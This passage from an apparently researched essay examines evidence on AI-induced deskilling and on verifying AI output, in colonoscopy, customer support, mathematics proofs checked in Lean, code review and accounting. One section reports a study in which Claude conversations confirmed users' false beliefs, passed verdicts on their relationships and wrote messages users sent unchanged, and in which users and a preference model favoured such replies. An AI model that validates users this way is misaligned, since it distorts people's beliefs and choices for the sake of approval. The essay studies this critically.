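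The study compared unaided colonoscopies from the roughly three months before the system arrived with those from the three months after. It left out the first 100 procedures at each centre, when the doctors were still getting used to the system. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had practised for almost 28 years on average.

| Period | Colonoscopies | Share with an adenoma found |
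|---|---|---|
| Before, without AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, or about a fifth. The confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole fall, though the true figure could be much smaller. The rate fell at all four centres. After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after the system arrived.

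The doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often as before (0.063 per colonoscopy, compared with 0.062). This is only mildly reassuring, because such growths are rare and the margin of error includes a rise or fall of nearly half.

The fall was also uneven. The rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women in the group and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, whose smaller drop could be due to chance. By these figures, the women did about a quarter of the unaided procedures but accounted for about two-thirds of the decline in detections. Perhaps doctors who search most carefully have the most to lose. But a group with an unusually high rate in one period will often have a more ordinary rate in the next, whatever happens in between, and Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility for the centres with the highest initial rates.

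Omer Ahmad of University College London called the study the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling, in a comment published with it and quoted by Scimex, a science news service. That description is accurate only if AI caused the fall, which the study's design can't establish.

### Other things that changed that winter

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from other changes that happened at the same time, and the patients may have changed too. Doctors in the study found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. If the share of older patients had fallen from about 65% to 37%, the detection rate would have dropped from 28.4% to 22.4% with no change in the doctors' skill. The actual change in age was far smaller, with the median falling from 62 to 59, and the second period included more men, which should have raised the rate.

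Age and sex can't account for the fall, then, but an unrecorded difference between the patients in the two periods might. The reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of the patients. If more patients in the second period had mild complaints, or had had a clear examination a few years earlier, there would have been fewer adenomas to find.

One reason to suspect such a change is that the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022 for most of the year, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, pointed out that doctors with nearly twice the workload may be more tired or have less time for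 each patient. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge the increase as a possible confounder. They had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they could not check whether the doctors were hurrying.

The results with AI also make the fall harder to interpret. A meta-analysis of 20 randomized trials had found that AI raises the detection rate by about 8 percentage points, so doctors who found adenomas in 28.4% of patients might have been expected to reach about 36% with its help, but they reached 25.3%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI, because the doctors in them also used it on other days and so did worse than usual without it. But the data would also fit if the winter's patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors were rushed, since either would lower the rate both with and without AI.

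Osmani also doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that the doctors had changed their habits instead. This seems more plausible than forgetting. Budzyń and colleagues themselves say that doctors who rely on AI may become less motivated and less focused without it, and cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was on. A doctor used to waiting for the AI's marker might search less actively when the AI is off. The effect on patients would be the same, but a habit should be easier to reverse than the loss of a skill.

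The journal published several letters about the study in December 2025. In one, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed the term "skill reallocation", suggesting that doctors may spend less effort on watching every frame and more on exposing the whole lining of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills needed when AI is missing or wrong. The hypothesis is reasonable, but Budzyń's data don't show that the doctors got better at anything else.

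Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov had the opposite concern: the study may understate the problem because its detection rate leaves out sessile serrated lesions, growths that look different from ordinary adenomas. Budzyń, Romańczyk and their colleague Yuichi Mori agreed in their reply that the effect could be larger for these lesions, since spotting them takes more mental effort. They didn't address the workload. They described the study as a source of hypotheses and called for rigorous trials to determine whether the effect is real.

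### Attempts to repeat the finding

Mori also worked on the closest thing to a replication so far. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with GI Genius, an AI system sold by Medtronic, then without it again. The study counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp and judged it to be at least 5 millimetres across. This is easier to record than an adenoma because it doesn't require a laboratory test.

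| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was gone. The less experienced doctors appear to have kept some of their gain, but their last group of patients was older and included fewer people with inflammatory bowel disease, and the doctors found fewer polyps in people with that disease. Adjusting for such differences removed almost all of the gain (odds ratio 1.03).

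This doesn't refute the Polish result, because both estimates are imprecise. The odds ratio was 0.93 (margin of error 0.76 to 1.12) for the experienced doctors and 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) in the Polish study. A real 20% reduction in the odds would be compatible with both.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest another way to reconcile the studies. When the Polish doctors' unaided work got worse, they were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The harm might therefore fade once people stop using AI. Even so, it would be a problem for hospitals, because most of them will presumably keep using AI and lose it only occasionally, when a system fails.

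A Japanese study doesn't fit this explanation well. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Taishi Okumura and colleagues report on a centre that installed AI in half of its examination rooms, so the doctors kept switching between working with and without it, as in Poland. The study ran from 2021 to 2023 and, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), included 53 doctors. Their unaided detection rates didn't decline, and those who had been good at finding adenomas beforehand continued to improve.

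Doctors may have improved through ordinary practice over the three years, which could have hidden some harm from AI. The patients examined with AI also differed from those examined without it, even though the researchers had matched them on recorded characteristics. Doctors found invasive cancer in 0.7% of patients examined with AI and 1.8% of those examined without it. *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team's response to its critics, attributes this gap mainly to unmeasured differences and says that studies of deskilling in colonoscopy vary too much to support definitive conclusions.

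*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. The Polish result is therefore an early warning, based on four clinics during an unusual winter. A better test would randomly choose which doctors get AI first. The Polish trial randomized only the days on which AI was used, so it had no doctors without AI for comparison.

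### Why a doctor would not notice

If the Polish fall in adenoma detection was real and AI caused it, Budzyń and colleagues could see it only because they pooled the records of 19 doctors. On average, each doctor did 42 of the unaided colonoscopies before the AI system arrived and 34 in the three months afterwards. At the overall detection rates, she would have found adenomas in 12 patients in the first period and in 7 or 8 in the second. With her old skill, she would have found them in 9 or 10 patients in the second period. That is a difference of two patients, and chance alone typically changes such a count by two or three.

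With so few cases, roughly a quarter of doctors whose true rate had fallen by 6 points would still have a higher observed rate. Four of the Polish doctors' observed rates rose, about as many as one would expect even if every doctor had got worse by the same amount.

To be reasonably sure of the fall, a doctor would need far more cases. A standard formula gives the number of procedures required in each period to tell a rate of p₁ from a rate of p₂:

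n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, counting apparent improvements as well as declines (a two-sided test). The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a change that is really there. With p₁ = 0.284 and p₂ = 0.224,

n = 7.84 × 0.377 / 0.0036 ≈ 821

A slightly more exact version of the formula gives 825 unaided colonoscopies in each period. At the average pace of doctors in the study, a doctor would need nearly five years to do that many before AI and another six years after it. Over that time, her patients, equipment and eyesight might all change. Halving the decline roughly quadruples the number of procedures needed, so detecting a drop from 28.4% to 25.4% would take about 3,400 in each period.

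The doctor also wouldn't learn about her mistakes one at a time. When she misses an adenoma, the patient goes home with a clear result. If the adenoma becomes cancer, it usually takes years to do so, and the patient may go to another hospital. Once the examination is over, the doctor can't look again at a part of the bowel she never inspected properly, whereas a reviewer of AI-written text can reread it.

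A hospital could get an answer in days rather than a decade by testing a doctor on recordings in which other experts have already located every growth. If she used to spot 80% of them, a fall in proportion to the Polish one would bring her down to about 63%. By the same formula, a test with a little over 100 growths, given before and after, would be enough to detect this. Watching a recording doesn't require her to steer the camera, so the test would miss any decline in how thoroughly she exposes the bowel.

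van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals record performance with AI and without it as separate figures, and schedule regular periods of work with the AI switched off. The first suggestion is useful mainly for whole departments, since one doctor's figures would be too noisy. The second would help her stay in practice even if nobody could measure whether she needed it.

### Customer-service workers during AI outages

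Another group of workers seems to have fared better when they lost access to AI. In a 2025 paper in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied customer-support agents who answered technical questions by chat. Their employer had given them an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT models, that suggested replies during the chats. According to *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a literature review that covers an early version of the paper, the data came from 5,179 agents. The assistant helped newer and less skilled agents a great deal and the best ones hardly at all.

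The assistant occasionally stopped working, leaving the agents without suggestions. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found that during these outages, agents who had used it for some time still handled chats faster than they would have been expected to if they had never had it. They seemed to have learned from the suggestions. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes the earlier study as evidence that the assistant passed the best agents' habits on to the others.

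The most obvious difference between the new agents and the Polish doctors is experience. A new agent has little skill to lose and much to learn, while a doctor who has done 2,000 colonoscopies may have little to learn from a marker on a screen. But experience can't be the whole explanation, because the less experienced doctors in Norway improved while they had AI and didn't clearly keep the improvement. In the randomized experiments, students and programmers who were new to the material also learned less when a chatbot gave them answers.

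The kind of help probably matters too. A suggested reply contains most of what the agent needs to learn, such as which question to ask first or how to calm an angry customer. She decides whether it fits and sees within a minute how the customer responds. After a few hundred chats, she may remember the good replies. The colonoscopy system shows where a polyp is but not how to search for one, and it does the watching that the doctor would otherwise practise. An agent who learns from suggestions is more like the programmers who asked for explanations than those who had the assistant write everything.

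The two studies also measured different things. Chats can become faster because an agent has memorized useful phrases, so speed is weak evidence that she would notice a wrong suggestion. In the Alibaba experiment, AI shortened the chats and raised customers' ratings, but it didn't reduce the number of customers who came back within three days. It also disrupted the work of the top performers. The gains that remain during an AI outage could also be in speed and courtesy, without better solutions.

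An outage is a useful natural experiment because it takes the AI away without warning, at a time the worker didn't choose. But outages are short, and agents who still remember last week's suggestions might cope well for an afternoon and less well after six months, especially once the company's products have changed. New agents also get faster with ordinary practice, so the estimate of what they learned from the assistant depends on how well the statistical model separates it from what they would have learned anyway.

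### What people hand over in conversations with Claude

Records of colonoscopies or support chats cover one narrow task, while chatbot companies have records of almost everything people use their chatbots for. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, and two co-authors are from outside the company. About 60% of the conversations were with the model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

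Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that a conversation could leave a person "situationally disempowered", meaning that her beliefs are false, her value judgements are not her own, or her actions don't fit her values. For example, a chatbot might confirm a user's suspicion that colleagues are spying on him, tell a woman that her partner is a narcissist, or write a break-up message that the user sends word for word. Since a transcript rarely shows what the user values, they mostly measured the *potential* for such harm. They compare this with a doctor's power over a patient, which creates a risk even if the doctor never misuses it.

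To protect privacy, AI models rather than people read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on each kind of distortion. It also rated four factors that might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and the user's vulnerability.

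Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe cases of each of the other two kinds appeared in between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations. About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, 76,000 of them would carry a severe risk of false beliefs.

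A moderate or severe risk of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all use. Users typically asked for the verdict or the script themselves, and rarely pushed back when they got it.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for evidence of actual harm, such as a user returning to say he regretted sending a message. They found that users had acted on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had taken regretted or otherwise misaligned actions in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, since most people who regret a message have no reason to tell the chatbot. Most users who had acted on false beliefs still held them, so they had nothing to report.

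All of these figures depend on the accuracy of the AI raters. Opus 4.5 came within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but this is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A rater that rated every conversation "mild" would meet it for all but the severe ones. Small errors also matter more when cases are rare. Suppose 5 in 10,000 conversations are truly severe and the rater finds them all, but also wrongly flags 3 in 10,000 of the others. Nearly 4 in 10 flagged conversations would be false alarms. The first screening step also missed about a tenth of the moderate and severe cases. The differences between subjects are probably more reliable than the exact rates because they are so large.

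### How users rated the flagged exchanges

Claude's users can give a reply a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. In a separate set of conversations with such feedback, from late 2024 to late 2025, Sharma and colleagues found that, for each of the three kinds of distortion, exchanges with a moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

Users might like these exchanges because the chatbot agrees with them, or because it spares them a hard decision. Either way, they judge the reply before they know its consequences. Some users who sent AI-drafted messages later wrote things like "it wasn't me", but they may well have been pleased with the drafts when they first read them. People who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't, so the result may not apply to everyone.

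The finding matters in practice because companies use people's preferences to train chatbots. Sharma and colleagues tested a *preference model*, a program that predicts which of two replies people would prefer and is used to guide training. Although its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, it sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher. A company that relied too heavily on users' immediate approval could therefore unintentionally make its chatbot more likely to make decisions for people, with their apparent consent.

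Among the rated conversations, the share with a moderate or severe risk rose over the year, particularly after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. The models had changed, but the mix of people who left ratings or how much users trusted AI may have changed too.

None of this measures skill. Sharma and colleagues exclude most deskilling from their definition of disempowerment, noting that someone who uses satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars is not disempowered. They also saw each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether a user who asks Claude to write every difficult message has forgotten how to write one, never knew how, or writes well to everybody else without help.

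### Asking people about their own skills

Researchers can use surveys to study work that leaves no convenient record. In a 2025 paper, Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research surveyed 319 knowledge workers (people who work mainly with information) about how they used generative AI. Participants described over 900 examples from their own jobs and reported whether they had thought critically about each task and how much effort that thinking took.

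People who had more confidence in the AI for a task reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in themselves reported more. Many also said their effort had shifted from producing material to checking facts, fitting the AI's answer into their work and overseeing the task as a whole.

The survey measured trust and critical thinking at the same moment, so it does not establish that trust in AI weakens people's thinking. Workers may trust the AI most on easy tasks, which need little thought anyway, and they may be right to trust it there. The survey also relies on workers' own reports, and their idea of critical thinking may differ from a psychologist's. For example, someone who reads an answer twice and finds it convincing may sincerely say that she evaluated it.

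The link with self-confidence is especially hard to interpret. Someone like David, the invented worker who didn't notice his own decline, is as confident as ever and believes he still checks the AI's work as carefully, so in a survey he looks like one of the people least at risk. Surveys can't detect a loss that respondents haven't noticed, and a larger sample would only measure their mistaken belief more precisely.

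In a 2026 survey of US clinicians, 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians said they worried about losing skills. Worry about future loss is different from a report that skills have already declined. Clinicians who had read about the Polish study might worry even if their own skills were intact. The figures also don't show that clinicians would notice a decline, since a person can worry about skill loss in general and still miss it in herself.

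A survey about skill loss can get the total right even when many people are wrong about their own skills. Suppose 40 of 100 doctors have become worse at reading scans, but only 20 of those 40 have noticed. Another 20 doctors, whose skills are fine, wrongly believe that they have declined, perhaps because the AI keeps finding things before they do. A survey would correctly report that 40% had lost skill, but a hospital that offered retraining to the 40 doctors who reported a loss would reach only half of those who needed it.

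Informal polls on internet forums have these problems and others. Respondents choose to take part, and people with strong feelings about AI are more likely to do so. The samples are also usually small. If 30 of 50 respondents say that AI has made them lazier, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way even if the sample were random, which it isn't. Such a poll can suggest questions for a proper study, for instance by revealing a kind of reliance that researchers hadn't thought of.

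Surveys are much better for finding out what people believe, which matters because beliefs guide behaviour. A doctor may welcome days with the AI switched off if she worries about her skills, and resent them if she doesn't. Surveys can also show which tasks people have stopped doing themselves, which a hospital or company needs to know before deciding what to test.

Survey answers become more informative when an employer can compare them with other records. If programmers say that they read every line of AI-written code before they approve it, the company can look up how long each file was open on their screens. If 500 lines were open for 20 seconds, the programmers either did not read every line or count skimming as reading.

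## Case reports: checking machine-made proofs, code and accounts

Case reports can show how a check failed but not how often checks fail, because people can write up only the failures that someone notices. Cases from mathematics, software, research and accounting are still worth comparing because they differ in how much a person can check without the skill needed to produce the work.

### Proofs that nobody can survey

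In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions, which computers took about 1,200 hours to check. In 1979, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko questioned whether this was a proof. Mathematicians had always been able to survey a proof, meaning go through it and see for themselves that it works. He argued that accepting the theorem changes what "proof" means, because part of the argument rests on the result of running a computer, which is something like an experiment.

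Surveying had not been a perfect safeguard either. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the same theorem in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for 11 years until Percy Heawood found the mistake. In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a version in Coq, a *proof assistant*, or software that checks proofs written in a formal language. Nobody could survey this version by hand, but people now had to trust Coq's proof-checking program instead of Appel and Haken's programs. Coq's checker is much smaller, and many other people had used it on other problems.

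### What a Lean check establishes

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased AI model. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), they form 372 families of related results, from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a proof assistant similar to Coq. Such a proof takes four steps:

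1. A person or an AI model writes the necessary definitions in Lean's language, usually building on a shared library.
2. They write the theorem as a formal statement that uses those definitions.
3. They write a proof of the statement.
4. Lean's *kernel*, a small program that is the same for every proof, checks that each step follows from the rules, the definitions and earlier theorems. If any step fails, it rejects the proof.

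The fourth step is verification in the full sense, because the kernel checks the proof without relying on the model that wrote it. The model's opacity does no harm here, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on how the model found it. But the kernel checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement. People still have to check whether that statement matches the theorem.

It can be hard to tell whether a theorem stated in Lean means what its readers expect. In ordinary arithmetic, x − 5 = 0 has one solution, but Lean's subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) never goes below zero. There, 3 − 5 is 0, and the equation has six solutions, from 0 to 5. A theorem about "the solutions of x − 5 = 0" could therefore pass Lean's check and still mislead its readers. Someone who knows both the mathematics and Lean's conventions has to read the definitions to notice the difference.

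The assumptions also need to be read. If a theorem's conditions contradict each other, the kernel will accept a proof of any conclusion, because anything follows from a contradiction. A writer can also add the hard part of a problem as an axiom, or mark a gap with "sorry", which tells Lean to treat the missing step as proved. Lean can list the axioms a proof uses and flag these gaps, so anyone who checks can find both easily. Quartz (2026) reported that an earlier OpenAI release of ten results, in August, contained no "sorry".

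A Lean check also doesn't establish that a result is new or worth having. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* describes how Thomas Bloom, who keeps the list, pointed out that the model had found existing papers he had missed. Bloom used "open" to mean only that he didn't know of a solution. If the proofs were correct, they would have passed a Lean check even though they weren't new.

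### The results without a Lean proof

The remaining 58% of the main results are best treated as unrefereed drafts. OpenAI itself calls the manuscripts "raw research data" and concedes that some of the unformalised ones may contain faults, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). In August, OpenAI had gone further, saying in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that it had helped to formalise the proofs and took responsibility for their correctness.

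Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. The case shows how one mistake can spread when a model's results build on one another. A Lean check reliably catches sign errors. OpenAI revised 14 more manuscripts to repair proofs, clarify conditions or correct citations.

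Press accounts disagree about who found the problems. Infobae, drawing on Scientific American, credits outside experts with finding the error that led to the withdrawals, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that it discovered the issues in an internal audit. The 17 manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release, but this is only the share in which someone had found a problem by then, not an error rate.

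Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some errors, possibly serious ones, and worries most about the results without a Lean proof. He wants OpenAI to also publish the problems that the model failed to solve. An example with invented numbers shows why the failures matter. Suppose the model correctly solved 350 of 4,000 problems, and on 1% of the other 3,650 it produced a wrong proof convincing enough to publish. Then about 37 of 387 published proofs, nearly a tenth, would be wrong. If the rate were 5%, about a third would be wrong. Readers who see only the published proofs can't tell which rate applies, so they can't tell how likely a proof is to be wrong unless it has been checked individually.

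Each manuscript needs a specialist to read it, and even specialists may struggle. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told Scientific American that some were AI slop he would probably have deleted if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten, in Chile, found that the ones he looked at cited other mathematicians better than he had seen before. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

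### When the Lean code and the paper differ

Nobody seems to have published a systematic outside audit of the 722 manuscripts. The most informative independent check since their release is of a proof that OpenAI had announced a month earlier. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the million-dollar problems in mathematics asks whether their solutions always stay smooth. OpenAI's model wrote a paper arguing that solutions can "blow up" in a finite time, along with a Lean version that passed the kernel's check.

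A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the paper with the Lean code. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) concludes that the code is not a faithful translation of the paper, so the check does not guarantee that the written proof is correct. In several places, the code assumes stricter limits on how fast functions change (their derivatives) than the paper does. Some claims, such as the intermediate result Lemma 8.6, are stronger in the paper than in the code.

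As a simpler analogy, suppose a paper states that every whole number has some property, but the Lean code proves it only for even numbers. The paper's statement might be false. The final theorem could still be true if the argument needs the property only for even numbers, and Lean would then accept the proof even though the paper's version had a gap.

Hansen thinks something like this has happened. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports his view that the Lean code reflects a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The difference may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether the equations can blow up, but it should matter a great deal to a mathematician who studies the paper to learn its method, because she might build on a lemma that nobody has proved.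 She is in much the same position as the programmer who got good advice about jacobi-2d with a false explanation.

The mismatch also qualifies the claim that Lean provides an independent check. The kernel is independent of OpenAI's model, but the translation from the paper into Lean is not, unless somebody else makes it or compares it with the paper line by line. *Unit* (2026), which describes a new proof checker, suggests making the comparison easier by giving each notion in the text one definition in the code with the same name, and each step its own entry. People would still have to read both versions, and the written proof would be longer than usual.

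OpenAI asked outside experts to examine some of its later results. One result, from late October, claims to disprove the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture about how slow any algorithm for a certain logic problem must be. The reviewers include two of the researchers who proposed the conjecture. According to SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*, they said in an open letter that taking part does not certify the result. The proof and its Lean version are public, so others can check them. OpenAI withheld another proof, a 1,147-page one about the equations of particle physics, while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The day before, an advisory group of mathematicians had recommended that companies not choose in advance who sees results first, because this makes access unequal and lends the company the reputations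 of the people it chooses.

Even a faithful and correct proof can leave mathematicians without much understanding. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* describes a case from July 2026, when an AI model helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. Anyone with the right training can confirm it with a short calculation, but it looked so miraculous that Terence Tao wrote an explanation of it as an exercise for himself. The paper also reports Tao's observation that people who prompt AI models for results often can't answer questions about them or give talks, and that fewer seminars and collaborations follow. Mathematicians could follow Appel and Haken's strategy, whatever they thought of the computer's part in it. The proofs Tao has in mind pass the check that Tymoczko worried about, but they don't give mathematicians the understanding they used to get from surveying a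 proof.

### Code review at a company that doubled its output

Most software has no close equivalent of the Lean kernel. Automated tests can show that a program gives the right answer on the cases someone thought to include. For other cases, companies rely on programmers to read one another's code. A programmer proposes a change to the shared code in a *pull request*, which colleagues review before someone merges or rejects it.

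He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with AI. The developers mainly used the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code. Among the 564 developers with enough data, monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. Developers chose when to start using AI, so AI may not have caused the whole increase. The researchers' preferred estimate of its effect is a 1.46-fold increase.

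| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment in review | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times. Reviewers were doing more work than before, which the percentages don't show. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were later about 310. The number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99. The typical pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so each one took more reading.

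Despite all this, the share of pull requests that *reverted* (undid) an earlier change fell slightly. A manager might take this as evidence that review had kept pace. But somebody has to notice a fault before anyone reverts it, so

share reverted = (share of changes with a serious fault) × (share of those faults that someone notices and undoes)

If 4% of a company's code changes are faulty and people notice half of the faults, the company reverts 2% of its changes. If 8% are faulty and people notice a quarter, it still reverts 2%. In the second case, the company makes twice as many faulty changes, and three times as many stay in its code (6% of changes instead of 2%). This could happen when fewer people read the code, because reading code is one of the ways they notice faults.

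He and colleagues found that developers who used AI as heavily as people did by April 2026 made about 1.8 times as many pull requests as before and 1.4 times as many reverts, so reverts fell by about a fifth as a share of pull requests. They also looked for bug fixes in the 7 and 14 days after a change and found no clear increase after AI-written ones, but many faults take longer to appear. A security hole can go unnoticed in a program for years, and code that is merely hard to maintain may never cause a revert. They conclude that the figures are evidence against a sudden drop in quality but can't rule out slower damage.

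After the target was set, AI-written pull requests in their data were about as likely to get a human review as others by the same author in the same month, and they drew slightly more comments. This doesn't suggest that reviewers singled out AI-written code for less attention. But by the end, about 90% of all pull requests were AI-written, so a general decline in review mostly affected AI-written code.

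Evidence from elsewhere is mixed, so it is unclear how far the company's experience applies to others. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, among merged pull requests in 332 active code repositories, people reviewed AI-written ones less often than others, typically by about 8 percentage points. There was no consistent gap under a different weighting by contributor.

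None of these studies tested whether reviewers had become worse at finding faults. When a reviewer approves a change without comment, she may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong, or she may have missed a fault because she has less practice at debugging than she once had. The company's records look the same in both cases. Debugging was the weakest area for the AI users in Shen and Tamkin's experiment.

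### AI-written research and the people who knew the answer

A research paper is harder to check than a program, because the experiments can run correctly and still not support the conclusion. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use for each question, and extra computing power for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

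They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, running hundreds of experiments and providing code to reproduce every result. Their main failings were in judgement. In one paper, the agent tried a few ways of detecting when a model's data had changed, found that none worked, and concluded that no such method could. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on the same question, called that conclusion "a huge leap". Rerunning the agent's code would not have exposed the problem, because the numbers were right.

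The agents' own reviewing system had made nearly the same criticism. It wrote in one report that a negative result from six hand-designed statistics didn't show that no advantage existed. The system never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. But it listed the serious faults among many minor ones, while the human experts recognized which faults were fatal. The agents responded to its reports mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to an outside AI reviewing tool that had recommended accepting early drafts.

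Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done equally well, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. The results therefore don't establish that AI reviewers can recognize bad research. The human grades have weaknesses too. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, had their own preferred answers to the questions and were co-authors of the study. Some of the study's core team were also publicly sceptical of claims that AI will soon improve itself without human help. The team released the reviews and as much of the other material as it could, so readers can judge the case themselves, but two papers are too few to estimate how often AI-written research fails. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, and the team plans to test newer models.

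The people who rejected the agents' work knew what to look for because they had spent months on the same questions themselves. Few papers get readers that well prepared. Conference reviewers often know less about the question and spend only a few hours on a paper. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and each would have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. If researchers delegate more of their projects to agents, fewer of them will be this well prepared to check agents' work.

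### How an accounting firm missed its own loss

In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied a firm where this kind of preparation had already disappeared. Its accountants, mentioned earlier, had left fixed assets (long-lived property such as buildings and machines) to rule-based software. The loss of expertise came to light after the firm stopped using the software.

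An invented example shows what the software did for them. A client buys a machine for $100,000 and spreads the cost evenly over ten years, so its recorded value falls by $10,000 a year. After four years the recorded value is $60,000, so if the client then sells the machine for $50,000, the accounts must show a loss of $10,000. An accountant who only enters the dates and prices gets the right report without needing to know any of this. She can work this way for years, and both she and her manager will see correct reports.

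Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss as a loop in which relying on the software made people complacent. They became less aware of what they were doing, because the software carried out the steps between the input and the report. They also put less effort into keeping up their knowledge of the rules and assessed the software's output less carefully. As their skills faded, they had more reason to rely on the software.

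The same thing happened in the organization as a whole. Managers had little reason to pay for training in a task that seemed to be going well, or to ask whether anyone could still do it by hand. So staff and managers could each take the other's lack of concern as a sign that nothing was wrong. The accountants remained responsible for the reports throughout, and the firm still appeared to have people who understood fixed assets.

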